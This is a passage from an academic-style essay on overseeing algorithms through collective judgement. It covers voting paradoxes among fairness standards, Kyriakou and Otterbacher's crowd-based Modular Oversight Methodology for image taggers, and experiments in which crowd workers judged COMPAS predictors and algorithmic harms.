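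### Disagreement

Even a small society with clear borders may be unable to agree on what it wants. Better information would not always settle the disagreement, because notions of fairness can conflict, as Harrison, Hanson and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that people's political views and personal experience influence which facts they think a court may fairly use in bail decisions.

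Three standards that van Berkel and colleagues describe can illustrate the difficulty. Group fairness gives each group an equal share of an outcome, such as loan approvals. Individual fairness treats people with similar characteristics similarly. Equality of opportunity offers the same prospects to people with equal talent and motivation, whatever their present position in society. Suppose that the bank's applicants fall into three groups of equal size, which rank the standards like this:

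| | Younger applicants | Older applicants | Recent immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Group fairness | Individual fairness | Equality of opportunity |
| Second choice | Individual fairness | Equality of opportunity | Group fairness |
| Third choice | Equality of opportunity | Group fairness | Individual fairness |

Group fairness beats individual fairness by two to one, because younger applicants and immigrants prefer it. Individual fairness beats equality of opportunity by the same margin, with the votes of younger and older applicants. But equality of opportunity beats group fairness, because older applicants and immigrants prefer it. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the paradox in the eighteenth century.

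In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can make any standard win by saving it for the final round. If the applicants first vote between group and individual fairness, group fairness wins and then loses to equality of opportunity. If they first vote between individual fairness and equality of opportunity, individual fairness wins and then loses to group fairness.

The example also creates a problem for Rahwan's idea of negotiating society's utility function. Such a function would give each standard a number, and three numbers can't form a cycle in which each is larger than the next. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) makes the same point about the scores developers use to train language models to follow human preferences. It also proves that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three options, so adding more standards to the ballot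 wouldn't remove the cycle in our example.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which limits what social choice methods can achieve, extends the problem far beyond majority voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions for turning individual rankings into a social one:

- The method must work whatever rankings people happen to hold.
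- It must produce a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society must prefer it too.
- Society's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only dictatorships meet all of these conditions, meaning that society always adopts one particular person's strict preferences. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) strengthened this result in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, showing that any method that has no dictator and meets the conditions other than the ban on cycles can produce a cycle through every option. Such a cycle gives no information about which option is best overall.

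The theorem rules out treating everyone equally only in systems that must also meet Arrow's other conditions. The Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place on each ballot, treats all voters equally. It escapes the theorem because a voter's opinion of a third option can affect how two others compare. People often draw broader conclusions from the theorem than it supports. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) mentions, for example, that it can help prove that no AI system can treat all its users and human supervisors equally.

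The usual response is to give up that last condition, and Conitzer and colleagues point out that this leaves many methods to choose from. These methods can produce different winners from the same ballots. In their example, 23 people rank options A, B and C. Four choose the order ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Majorities also prefer B to C and C to A, which creates a cycle. A third method, ranked pairs, discards the narrowest victory in the cycle, A's over B, and elects B. A society using one of these methods would have to agree on it before anyone saw the ballots.

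Arrow also didn't show that every vote produces a cycle. If all rankings of three options were equally likely, a large electorate would produce a cycle only about 9% of the time. Cycles can't arise when the options lie on a single scale and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite. A vote on how strict the bank's cut-off should be might well meet these conditions. The theorem also concerns rankings, which don't show how much people gain or lose. The negotiators in the driverless city have that information and can use it.

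People who disagree can still make a collective decision, but the result can depend on the procedure, so they need a reason to accept the procedure even when they lose. This applies to a parliament as well as to an entire society.

### Access

Companies guard their systems partly for commercial reasons. A bank may fear that competitors will copy its scoring model or that applicants will learn to cheat it. If the bank opened its fraud detector to 50 million citizens, the fraudsters among them could study it too. Often people don't know there is a system to inspect. Among the policies it examined, *Between Niti and Nyaya* found none in force that gave a person claiming public benefits an AI-specific right to learn that AI was involved, challenge its role or have its errors corrected.

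Outsiders can still study a system from its behaviour, as Latanya Sweeney did with search advertisements. This works less well for loans, because a member of the public can't safely send a bank hundreds of false applications. Most of the secrecy around such systems comes from law and business practice, which a legislature can change. It could require the bank to open its records to inspectors who must keep them confidential, so competitors and fraudsters would learn nothing. Crowd workers recruited by the bank see only what it chooses to show them, so secrecy is a stronger argument for independent inspectors than for crowds.

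### How much the argument proves

A whole society can't oversee its algorithms directly, mainly because citizens lack the time and expertise to inspect every system. Rahwan never asked them to. He compared his proposal to public feedback on laws, and wrote that citizens in a democracy judge their institutions without being involved in the details. If oversight counted as social only when everyone took part in all of it, democratic lawmaking wouldn't count either, because hardly any voters read the laws that bind them.

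The other obstacles are serious, but they affect small groups as well as large ones, so they are not reasons to replace a society with a crowd. In a panel of 100 people, as in a nation, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) proves versions of Arrow's theorem for methods that infer a population's wishes from a sample. Someone still has to decide whom the panel represents and persuade the company to show the panel the system.

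A better practical objection concerns the channels that Rahwan's own version depends on, such as elections and public consultation. Voters choose a government for many reasons, and few will change their vote over a credit score. Consulting the public on a new regulation can take months, while a company may change its model in a week. Rahwan expected advances in data science to shorten the time between finding a problem and adjusting the policy. It is unclear whether public institutions can keep up, but that depends little on how many hours every citizen would need to inspect every system.

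### Who else can stand in for a society

If a whole society can't do the work, a smaller group has to do it on society's behalf. Conitzer and colleagues consider ways to form that group when AI developers can't consult everyone their systems affect. The developers could select a representative group, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let the affected people elect representatives. People could also delegate their say to someone they trust, who could pass it on in turn. Young children and others who can't easily express their preferences might need someone to speak for them. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers and researchers have often used Mechanical Turk and similar services instead, and think the choice of group deserves more discussion.

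Societies already have several other bodies that act for them, and each could do something different about the bank's algorithm:

| Stand-in | How people get a place | What it could do about the bank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected legislature | Voters choose them | Set rules for every lender | Elections turn on many issues at once |
| Regulator | The government appoints them | Inspect private records and impose penalties | It may rely on the industry for information |
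| Court | Governments or voters choose the judges | Decide whether the bank broke the law and order a remedy | It usually acts after the harm, and only if someone sues |
| Standards body | Companies and other organisations send experts | Write technical requirements for fairness tests | Few affected people have the time or training to join |
| Mini-public | A lottery selects citizens | Study the question, discuss it and recommend a rule | The authorities may ignore its advice |
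| Paid crowd | Workers sign up and choose tasks | Judge the system's inputs or decisions | It has no power over the bank |

Official bodies can also represent a society badly. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* finds that the EU's standard-setting under the AI Act has serious shortcomings in transparency, inclusiveness and accountability. A participant in the research for *Between Niti and Nyaya* complained that community voices, activists and young people were absent, including people who might oppose data centres planned for their area.

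These bodies nevertheless have powers that a paid crowd lacks. A legislature can forbid the bank to use postcodes, a regulator can check whether it has stopped, and a court can order it to compensate a rejected applicant. But a developer can consult a crowd within days, at little cost, and before the first customer applies for a loan.

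## Crowd workers as a simulated society

*In humans, we trust* (Kyriakou and Otterbacher, 2023) outlined the Modular Oversight Methodology, a way for developers to consult a crowd about a system before and after its release. In *Modular oversight methodology* (2024), they set out its five phases and dismissed full society-in-the-loop as impractical. Developers who follow the method recruit crowd workers as a simulated society, which gives judgements in society's place but has no power over the decision.

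Developers can swap parts of the method to suit the case. A team checking a medical system might add doctors to the crowd and health law to the rules, while a lender would need neither. Kyriakou and Otterbacher designed the method mainly for developers who build products from components they can't inspect. For example, a company can rent an image tagger, a service that receives a photograph and returns words describing it. The company sees the photograph and the words, but not the model or its training data.

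Such services have made offensive mistakes. In 2015 Google Photos tagged a picture of two Black people as "gorillas". In *Person, Human, Neither*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues examined the tags that automated services gave to images of people. They found that the people whom the services failed to recognise as human often belonged to marginalised social groups. Many apps may use the same tagging service, so its mistakes can spread to products whose makers did not cause them.

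### Testing without a correct answer

Programmers usually test software by comparing its output with the right answer. For a payroll program, they can work out a few salaries by hand. Testers call the source of the right answer a "test oracle", and they have an "oracle problem" when there is no such source.

In 1981 Davis and Weyuker suggested getting round this problem by running several programs written to the same specification on the same input and investigating any differences in their outputs. Metamorphic testing, a later technique, needs only one program. The tester compares its outputs for inputs related in a known way. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.7 still knows that sin(π − x) = sin x, so the program should return the same value for 1.7 and for π − 1.7, which is about 1.44. The program has a fault if the two values differ, but it may be wrong even if they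 match, since a program that returned zero for every input would pass.

A developer can use both techniques on an image tagger. She can send one photograph to several services and compare the tags, although this won't reveal a stereotype that all the services share. She can also change one feature of a photograph and see which tags change. If she darkens the background, the tags describing the person should stay the same. If she replaces a man with a woman in the same pose and clothes, "man" should become "woman", but "doctor" should not become "nurse". It is less clear whether "handsome" may become "pretty", or "serious" become "angry". That depends on what people consider demeaning, so she won't find the answer in the software's specification.

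Kyriakou and Otterbacher propose using a crowd of workers with conflicting values as a "testing socio-oracle". The workers would supply inputs that challenge the system and judge its outputs, which might expose problems that the developers hadn't thought to look for.

Crowd workers are an imperfect oracle, because ninety of them may give several incompatible answers and they bring their own prejudices. In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher had Mechanical Turk workers describe images of people. Psychologists have found that people describe others who fit a stereotype in more abstract terms, for example by calling a man "clever" rather than saying that he is reading. The workers did this too, and more strongly when they saw an image's popular tags. *Social B(eye)as* compared six image taggers with crowd workers from two English-speaking regions, and only the workers gave any explicitly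 offensive descriptions.

A developer can't assume that a tag is harmless just because no worker objects to it. But these results don't show that crowds are bad at judging tags, since describing a photograph and criticising someone else's description are different tasks.

### Diversity-in-the-loop

The answers also depend on who is in the crowd. Kyriakou and Otterbacher want developers to decide which traits the workers should have and to monitor the mix of workers during the work, so that the group approximates a society. They call this diversity-in-the-loop.

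Kyriakou and Otterbacher distinguish two kinds of diversity. Objectual diversity concerns observable traits, such as sex, ethnicity, age, national origin, and membership of a religious or political organisation. Functional diversity concerns traits that take longer to notice, including a person's values, personality, skills, role at work, and cultural and economic background. They also suggest considering relevant experience. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, for example, found that people who had attended a bail hearing tended to think it less fair for a court to use a defendant's juvenile record in bail decisions. A developer who recruited only by age and sex could easily miss this difference.

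Functional traits are harder to recruit for. If a platform lets developers filter workers by country but not by economic status, they have to ask about economic status in a screening questionnaire and trust the replies. Even observable traits are hard to verify online, where developers usually rely on what workers have entered in their profiles.

A developer also can't recruit for every trait at once. Suppose she wants both sexes, four age bands, five regions, three income levels, and people with and without experience of hiring staff. That makes 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 240 combinations, so a crowd of 90 would leave at least 150 empty. Kyriakou and Otterbacher accept that no list of traits can be complete. They expect some factors to matter in most settings and others only in particular fields, but leave identifying them to later research. For now, diversity-in-the-loop helps a developer keep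 a crowd close to a target mix of traits, but gives her little help in choosing that mix.

### The five phases

Kyriakou and Otterbacher give the example of a developer who is considering a third-party image tagger for a system that helps choose among job candidates. Suppose the customers are hospitals. In Fast Forward's *KeepA(n)I*, an interview about a related project, Otterbacher mentions that a tagger might label women "nurse" more often than "doctor". The developer wants to know whether this tagger does anything similar. The numbers in the rest of the example are invented.

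Most of the important decisions come in the preparation phase. The developer and other people with a stake in the system, whom Kyriakou and Otterbacher call the overseers, agree on the system's aims and on the ethical norms and laws that apply to it. These make up the algorithmic social contract for the exercise. The overseers also design the task and choose the platforms, the crowd size, the pay, the traits to recruit for and the measures to report. The developer then connects the tagger and the platforms to the software that runs the test.

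Here the overseers are two developers, a hospital's head of recruitment and an employment lawyer. They agree that tags may describe clothing and setting but must not make women look less qualified than men. They collect 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a man and a woman with similar clothes, pose and background. They plan to recruit 90 workers, including 30 aged 50 or over, and to pay each €2 for ten minutes' work. Each worker will see ten photographs of women and ten of men, so every photograph will receive nine judgements. The overseers will pay €180 in wages, plus the platform's commission.

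The overseers also set a pass mark. They will reject the tagger in its present form if workers' rate of objection to the tags is more than five percentage points higher for women's photographs than for men's. Kyriakou and Otterbacher tell overseers to choose their measures in advance but don't ask for a pass mark. Without one, the overseers could wait for the results before deciding how much stereotyping to accept.

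In the recruitment phase, the developer posts the task and workers start to accept it. She can change the mix of workers as they join. Only five of the first 45 workers are 50 or over, so she reserves 25 of the remaining 45 places for that age group and reaches her target of 30.

This adjustment can change the result. Suppose workers under 50 object to the tags in 30% of their judgements on women's photographs, and older workers in 12%. If one worker in nine were 50 or over, as in the first half of recruitment, the crowd would object in 28% of its judgements. With one in three, it objects in 24%.

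In the next phase, inspection, the workers judge the tags while the overseers watch the results arrive. Each worker looks at a photograph with its tags, flags any that seem to rest on a stereotype, and records an objection if the tags would be unacceptable in a hiring tool. The software turns these answers into the measures that the overseers chose earlier. If the answers seem inadequate, the overseers can return to the recruitment phase and recruit for different traits. Here they notice that many objections concern the tags "nurse" and "doctor", and that nobody in the crowd has worked in a hospital. They recruit 20 people who have and give them the same task.

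Once all the workers have finished, the overseers review the figures and the written comments. These are the results for the photographs of women:

| Workers | Number of workers | Judgements | Objections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 60 | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| 50 or over | 30 | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| Original crowd | 90 | 900 | 216 | 24% |
| Added hospital workers | 20 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
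| Everyone | 110 | 1,100 | 296 | 27% |

For the photographs of men, the original crowd objected in 8% of its judgements and the hospital workers in 10%. The gap between women and men is therefore 16 points in the original crowd and about 18.5 points with the hospital workers included. The tagger fails either way, but if the overseers had set the pass mark at 17 points, it would have passed with the original crowd alone and failed once the hospital workers were added.

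The overseers have to decide how much weight to give the hospital workers. They might treat the 40% as a warning from the people who know the setting best, or think that 20 hospital workers in a crowd of 110 are too many. Each worker also gave ten judgements, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so 900 judgements from 90 people are weaker evidence than one judgement each from 900 people.

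If the overseers find the results insufficient or unrepresentative, they can also return to recruitment from this phase and run the task again. They make that judgement themselves, so they could keep recruiting until they got results they liked.

In the decision phase, the software produces reports for the overseers, who interpret the findings and decide what to do about them. The crowd workers have no vote in this phase. The overseers might choose another tagger, or block all job titles from the tags and start a new test. Kyriakou and Otterbacher make repairs optional. If the developer doesn't fix the system, a person using it can still contest and override a harmful output.

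Both feedback loops return to the recruitment stage rather than the preparation stage, so no step requires the overseers to reopen the contract. If 50 of the original 90 workers write that a hospital shouldn't analyse applicants' photographs at all, the overseers can give this weight in their decision, but they can also leave the contract as it is. This differs from Rahwan's proposal, in which the affected groups negotiate the terms, because here the overseers write them and the workers help to check whether the tagger meets them.

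### Repeating the test over a system's life

A developer can run the five phases more than once. Before building the hiring system, she can compare taggers and drop the worst. During development, she can check whether the finished parts together treat people fairly. After release, she can keep testing, because a model may become less accurate as the photographs it receives become less like those it was trained on.

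Crowds can also help before there is any output to judge. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (2022) had crowd workers rate the likely effects of algorithmic decision tools and explain their ratings. The researchers used software to group the explanations by topic and measured how much each additional worker contributed. The explanations covered whether the effects would be good or bad, which areas of society they would reach, less tangible kinds of impact, and worries about algorithms such as privacy and bias. Overseers need evidence of what each added worker contributes to choose a crowd's size, because Kyriakou and Otterbacher tell them to set a number but don't explain how to calculate it.

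### From three groups to one crowd

Affected people had a clearer role in the 2023 version. For that paper, Kyriakou and Otterbacher searched the research on human oversight, kept about 550 publications as relevant, and studied five influential ones closely. They concluded that oversight depends on transparency, explainability, accountability, trust, and law and ethics. They then sketched the methodology, without the five phases, and said it should preferably involve three groups: a team of experts from several fields, members of the public the system doesn't affect, and people it does affect.

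In the hospital example, the experts might be engineers and employment lawyers, and the affected people would be applicants. Suppose that applicants object to 40% of the tags and the unaffected public to 20%. A developer who consulted the groups separately would see the difference. If she recruited a single crowd of 90 unaffected people and 10 applicants, the overall objection rate would be 22%, and she might not check whether the groups differed.

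Kyriakou and Otterbacher didn't follow their own recommendation very closely even in 2023. Their example was COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Experts would check the program against laws and guidelines, and citizens would help look for social harm, but defendants had no task of their own.

The 2024 version relies mainly on crowd workers. Experts can join them in specialised fields such as medicine, and the overseers may include other stakeholders, but affected people no longer form a separate group. A developer could include people in much the same position as the applicants by recruiting workers who have recently applied for hospital jobs. However, she doesn't have to select for this trait, which is one of many she might choose.

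The practical case for the change is that a developer can recruit a crowd quickly and cheaply enough to retest the tagger after each update, whereas assembling three groups each time would be slow. A reasonable compromise would be to use the crowd for routine tests and consult applicants separately before the first release and after any major update.

### Trials on image taggers

Otterbacher and her colleagues spent several years studying how people judge image taggers before they published the five phases. In one experiment from *What Makes an Image Tagger Fair?*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues showed participants a photograph with two descriptions, one written by a person, to find out what makes a description seem fair.

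*OpenTag* (2020) presented a platform on which people upload an image and compare the tags that several services give it. Researchers can study how users perceive the tags and use the data for further audits. The comparison resembles the old technique of running several programs on the same input, except that a person judges the differences. Since users choose the images, they may test cases that the researchers would have missed.

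A 2021 feasibility study came closer to the hiring example. The researchers asked whether microtask crowdsourcing could supply a diverse pool of data for evaluating how fairly taggers analyse professional profile photographs. They recruited workers from three distinct regions because judgements of fairness are subjective. The study was still in progress when they presented it. They described a way to analyse how diverse the images were and left the evaluation of fairness for a later phase, so they did not test whether a crowd finds faults that developers overlook.

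The group developed the approach further in KeepA(n)I, a project funded with €200,000 from Cyprus's Research and Innovation Foundation. In *The KeepA(n)I Project*, a University of Trento talk abstract, Otterbacher contrasts the project with methods that measure whether individuals or groups receive fair results. Her team instead looked for social stereotypes in a system's data and output, and used crowdsourcing to learn how people in different cultures and settings judged them. According to the Open University of Cyprus, the project ended on 30 June 2024. The team showed a prototype to stakeholders three weeks later.

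*KeepA(n)I* (Christoforou, Nicolaou and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting platform. A developer can ask a crowd descriptive questions, about which stereotypes appear in the tags, and normative questions, about whether those stereotypes are a problem for the intended use. A worker might notice that a tagger labels women "pretty" and men "confident", and consider this harmless in a holiday album but unacceptable in hiring. If the developer asked only whether the tags were acceptable, she couldn't tell whether the workers had missed the stereotype or had seen it and didn't mind.

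The group has also looked for ways to check the crowd itself. In *A Crowdsourcing Approach for Identifying Potential Stereotypes in the Collected Data*, Christoforou, Orphanou and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers describe images of people in their own words and also choose from fixed answers. They analysed both to assess whether the descriptions matched stereotypes about gender, age and body weight. A developer could use this method to find prejudiced answers before relying on a crowd, but she would then have to decide whether to remove them. If she removed them all, her simulated society would be less prejudiced than the real one, which might make it a better judge of the tags but a poorer guide to what the public thinks.

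### What remains untested

None of these trials tests the five phases as a whole. The 2024 paper is conceptual, and Kyriakou and Otterbacher acknowledge that they didn't investigate whether the methodology reduces bias or works at a large scale. The 2025 paper on KeepA(n)I describes the platform and discusses a use case, but doesn't measure how well it works.

Kyriakou and Otterbacher also foresee difficulties in getting companies to use the method, since companies want to keep their data private and may do no more than the law requires. Language models add another difficulty, because developers can build the same model into many different products and would need to oversee each one quickly. A worker can judge the few words a tagger returns for a photograph in half a minute, but a chatbot can produce pages of text on any subject, so even a large crowd would see only a tiny sample of its behaviour.

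Researchers could test the central claim fairly cheaply. They could add stereotyped tags to 50 of 500 photographs, then count how many a crowd, the developers and automated bias-checking software each found. Repeating the test with a second crowd, recruited to the same targets, would show how much the result depended on who took part. If one crowd found 40 of the planted tags and the other only 20, a developer would have little reason to trust a single run.

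That experiment would cover only stereotypes the researchers already recognised. Kyriakou and Otterbacher also hope that a diverse crowd will reveal problems nobody expected, which is harder to test. A developer could record the crowd's objections before release and compare them with later complaints from recruiters and applicants. This comparison would still miss harms that nobody noticed. For example, an applicant whom a hospital never interviewed may not know that a tagger had described her photograph.

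## What crowd workers' judgments of algorithms have shown

Researchers have tried several of the jobs that Kyriakou and Otterbacher's method gives to a crowd, asking workers which facts a model should use, what harm a system might do, and how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many of these experiments use records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained to examine the risk-scoring program COMPAS. The records show who reoffended within two years, so researchers can check predictions against them. The workers took part before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they probably answered without help from a chatbot.

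### Choosing the facts a model may use

In the most detailed experiment, van Berkel and colleagues asked 90 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States which of 11 predictors, or facts about a defendant, a model of reoffending should include. Nine came from the Broward County records: age, sex, race, earlier adult charges, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, the seriousness of the current charge, and two COMPAS risk scores. The researchers made up the other two, height and dominant hand, and drew graphs in which tall and left-handed defendants reoffended more often.

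Each worker joined an online chat room, where a bot explained the task and showed one graph at a time. The worker voted in private on whether to include the predictor and then typed a reason. Thirty workers did this alone. Another 30 worked in ten groups of three, each with a randomly chosen leader who decided when the group moved on. The remaining 30 worked in ten groups without a leader, which moved on only when every member had signaled that they were ready. Group members could discuss their reasons, and if their first vote was split, they voted again, still in private.

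Most workers wanted to include the number of earlier charges (93.3%) and age (86.7%) as predictors. Only about 12 of the 90 (13.3%) accepted left-handedness as a sign of a future criminal, and the majority also rejected height. Most workers had therefore understood the task well enough to doubt a convincing graph.

Other workers deferred to the graphs. One wrote about race, "I really hate to include this one, but the chart doesn't lie". The researchers wanted people to judge whether a court may fairly treat a defendant as more dangerous because of his racial group, but the chart could show only that reoffending rates differed between groups.

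### How the format changed the verdict

Both kinds of group voted to exclude race as a predictor, but the people working alone did not. A developer's conclusion about whether the crowd accepted race as a predictor would therefore have depended on whether participants worked alone or in groups.

Discussion is a plausible reason. In one group, a worker wrote that race doesn't inherently make anyone more likely to reoffend. Another, who had voted to include race, replied that on reflection it shouldn't be a factor. But opinion on race was fairly evenly divided, and with 30 workers in each format, a few different people might have changed the result.

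Weak arguments sometimes persuaded workers. One worker pointed out that drunk driving is a felony in some states and a misdemeanour in others, and the rest of the group turned against using the seriousness of the charge. The objection would matter if courts in several states adopted the model, but it was weak for the data the workers were shown, which all came from one county.

The groups disagreed at first in 74 cases, which led to 222 second votes. In 25 cases, two members won over the third. In five, one member persuaded the other two, and in nine, the majority switched sides without becoming unanimous. In the remaining 35, the majority stayed the same and the dissenter held out. Discussion therefore reversed the majority in 14 of the 74 cases.

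Workers changed their minds about twice as often in groups with a leader, and the difference came from the women:

| | Groups with a leader | Groups without a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Second votes cast | 96 | 126 |
| Share of votes that changed | 30.2% | 15.1% |
| Share of women's votes that changed | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Share of men's votes that changed | 18.6% | 18.9% |

The leader controlled only the pace of the conversation and couldn't see how anyone voted. The leader's gender made no difference. If the pattern is real, giving a group a leader makes women's first opinions count for less, and a developer who looked only at the final votes wouldn't detect this.

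But the evidence for this is thin. The difference between women and men in led groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The test treats the 96 votes as independent, but at most 30 people cast them, so a few easily persuaded women could have produced much of the gap. The result gives developers good reason to record first votes as well as final ones, but it is still too weak to justify abolishing group leaders.

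### Agreement with the majority

There is no answer key for fairness, so van Berkel and colleagues measured how often each group or lone worker agreed with the majority of all 90 participants. Of 11 predictors, people working alone matched the majority on an average of 8 (72.7%), groups with a leader on 9.5 (86.4%) and groups without one on 8.9 (80.9%). Only the difference between groups with a leader and lone workers was statistically significant.

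The researchers treat the most popular view as the most socially acceptable one, but say it need not be correct. This distinction matters for the two COMPAS scores, which the majority voted to include even though the workers had not been told how COMPAS calculated them. One worker assumed that professionals had made the assessment and called it "pretty scientific". Others refused to accept a number of unknown origin, which was sensible because any bias in the scores would pass into the new model. A group that rejected both scores for this reason and followed the majority on everything else would have scored only 9 out of 11.

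Discussion can also raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose 70% of people hold some view, and researchers put them at random into groups of three in which a lone dissenter always gives way. The view then prevails in every group where at least two members hold it, so the share of people who end up holding it is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78.

Agreement with the majority rose from 70% to 78%, and it would have risen whether or not the majority's view was sound. The comparison also favoured the groups, because their members were 60 of the 90 voters whose votes determined the majority view. On race, the lone workers' verdict therefore counted as a departure from a standard that the groups had largely set.

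The finding on diversity has the same problem. Van Berkel and colleagues scored each group on how much its members varied in age, gender, race and income, and found that more diverse groups agreed more with the sample's majority, especially after discussion. A diverse group resembles the whole sample more than three similar people do, so its votes should tend to match the majority's even when the majority is wrong.

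Twenty groups are also too few to establish the pattern. The researchers plotted the groups but reported no statistical test of the link. If 20 groups showed a correlation of 0.4 between diversity and agreement, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.05 and 0.72. Half of the groups had leaders, and if those groups happened to be more diverse, their leaders might explain some of the agreement. The experiment suggests a hypothesis about diversity-in-the-loop that is worth testing with several hundred groups.

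### Prompts and feedback

Duan, Ho and Yin (2022), in *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, tested task formats on a much larger scale. They had 949 Mechanical Turk workers in one experiment and 910 in another read short profiles of Broward County defendants, including their race, and estimated the risk that each would reoffend within two years. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of seven formats:

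- The worker simply gave an estimate.
- The worker considered why the opposite answer might be right.
- The worker also judged an imaginary defendant who was identical except for race.
- The worker had to spend at least 15 more seconds on the case.
- The worker saw how most people in an earlier study had answered.
- The worker saw the prediction of a model trained to make false alarms equally often for Black and white defendants.
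- The worker learned after each answer whether the defendant had in fact reoffended.

Nobody discussed the cases with anyone else, so the experiment tests private reflection and feedback rather than conversation.

None of the formats significantly improved accuracy. The median worker was right less than 60% of the time in every format, when a coin toss would have been right about half the time. The formats did change how strict people were. Workers who saw other people's answers predicted reoffending most often, and those who saw the model's predictions tended to be among the most lenient. The earlier participants had been stricter than the average worker and the model more lenient, so Duan and colleagues think people moved towards whatever they saw. If a developer shows workers a running tally, the strictness of the first few people could spread through the whole crowd, and the developer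 could mistake the result for a consensus.

The formats made no clear difference to racial fairness in ordinary cases. Duan and colleagues also looked at 17 profiles on which Black and white participants in the earlier study had disagreed by at least 50 percentage points, with each group judging defendants of the other race more harshly. On these profiles, workers who saw the fair model's predictions treated Black and white defendants more equally than workers in three other formats, including the one with an imaginary defendant of another race. However, the researchers report no significant improvement over the plain task. Using a model to correct the crowd would also be circular if the crowd's job were to check models.

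The workers also took a short test of careful thinking, made up of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Those who did well on it made more accurate and less strict predictions, but they treated the two racial groups less equally. Duan and colleagues don't know why. If other studies confirm this, a developer who uses such puzzles to screen workers will get more accurate predictions but possibly more discrimination.

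### Politics and experience

Crowd judgments depend on who is in the crowd as well as on the format. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 329 Americans on Prolific to rate, from 1 to 7, how fair it would be for a bail algorithm to use each of eight facts about a defendant. The current charge and adult criminal record scored highest, juvenile record scored lower, and age, gender and race scored lowest.

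Ratings varied most consistently with political views. On a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", each step toward conservative was associated with a rating 0.236 points higher on average, or nearly a full point from one end to the other. But people of different political views ranked the eight facts in almost the same order.

A developer could therefore get stable or unstable answers from the same crowd, depending on what she asks. Suppose liberals rate the use of juvenile felonies at 3.6 and conservatives rate it at 4.4. If the developer accepts every fact that scores above 4, a mostly liberal crowd will reject juvenile felonies and a mostly conservative one will accept them. If she instead asks which three facts are least fair to use, the two crowds will probably agree.

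Personal experience was linked to fewer of people's answers. About 48 of the respondents had attended a bail hearing. They rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than other people did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower, after the researchers adjusted for politics, age, education and other characteristics. Their ratings of the other six facts didn't differ significantly from other people's.

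This doesn't prove that attending a bail hearing changes people's minds, because those who attend one may already differ from those who never do. The researchers also compared ten characteristics with eight ratings, and about four of those 80 comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. The results for bail hearings met a stricter 1% level and both concerned juvenile records, so chance is a less likely explanation, but another study should check them.

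Having a stake in an algorithm's decisions may affect people's judgments of it more than having watched a hearing. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others on an algorithm for awarding Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification, in which workers had a stake. People thought the algorithm less fair when it decided against them. Crowd workers judging a bail or credit algorithm are usually unaffected by its decisions, so they may be more impartial than the people it affects, but also slower to notice its faults.

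### Foreseeing harm

In *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, Barnett and Diakopoulos asked crowd workers a more open question. They used data from a service that finds American government algorithms for journalists to investigate. For each algorithm, five Mechanical Turk workers read a description, rated how strongly they agreed that it could harm society, and explained the rating. After discarding poor answers, the researchers had 2,560 explanations covering 745 algorithms.

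Some workers thought of consequences well beyond an algorithm's purpose. One system picked factories for inspection, which raises questions of risk and public safety. Workers added that if it shut factories unnecessarily, people could lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health could suffer. Another worker feared that a map of fire risk would lead firefighters to neglect the places it missed.

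Asking more workers produced more topics. On average, one worker's explanation covered 3 of the 21 topics, while explanations from two workers covered 5, from three 6.5, from four 7.8 and from five 8.7. Barnett and Diakopoulos conclude that five workers may be enough for a robust assessment, though more workers might still raise a few further topics.

These figures are weaker evidence of diverse ideas than they seem. The 21 topics include "positive", "negative" and "neutral", so approval of an algorithm and indifference to it count as two topics. The total would also rise with the number of explanations even if topics were assigned at random. If each explanation received three of the 21 topics at random, five explanations would cover 21 × (1 − (18/21)⁵), or about 11 different topics. Barnett and Diakopoulos acknowledge that they may have measured the volume of ideas rather than their diversity.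 They didn't compare the workers with the algorithms' developers or check whether the predicted harms occurred.

The quality of the explanations was also a problem. The researchers' filter rejected about a third of the 15,300 that workers wrote, mostly because they gave no real reason for the rating. A developer who wants five useful explanations can expect to pay for seven or eight.

Barnett and Diakopoulos also compared the workers' answers with an established list of ethical concerns about algorithms. Workers raised biased data and harmful results, but the researchers couldn't clearly identify three other concerns in their answers: that nobody may understand how an algorithm reaches its conclusions, that it may gradually transform society, and that it may be hard to tell who is responsible for the damage. The task partly explains these gaps, since workers saw only a brief description and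 nobody asked them whom they would hold accountable. A developer could ask about responsibility directly, but only if she had already thought of the problem.

### Whether crowds share the biases they look for

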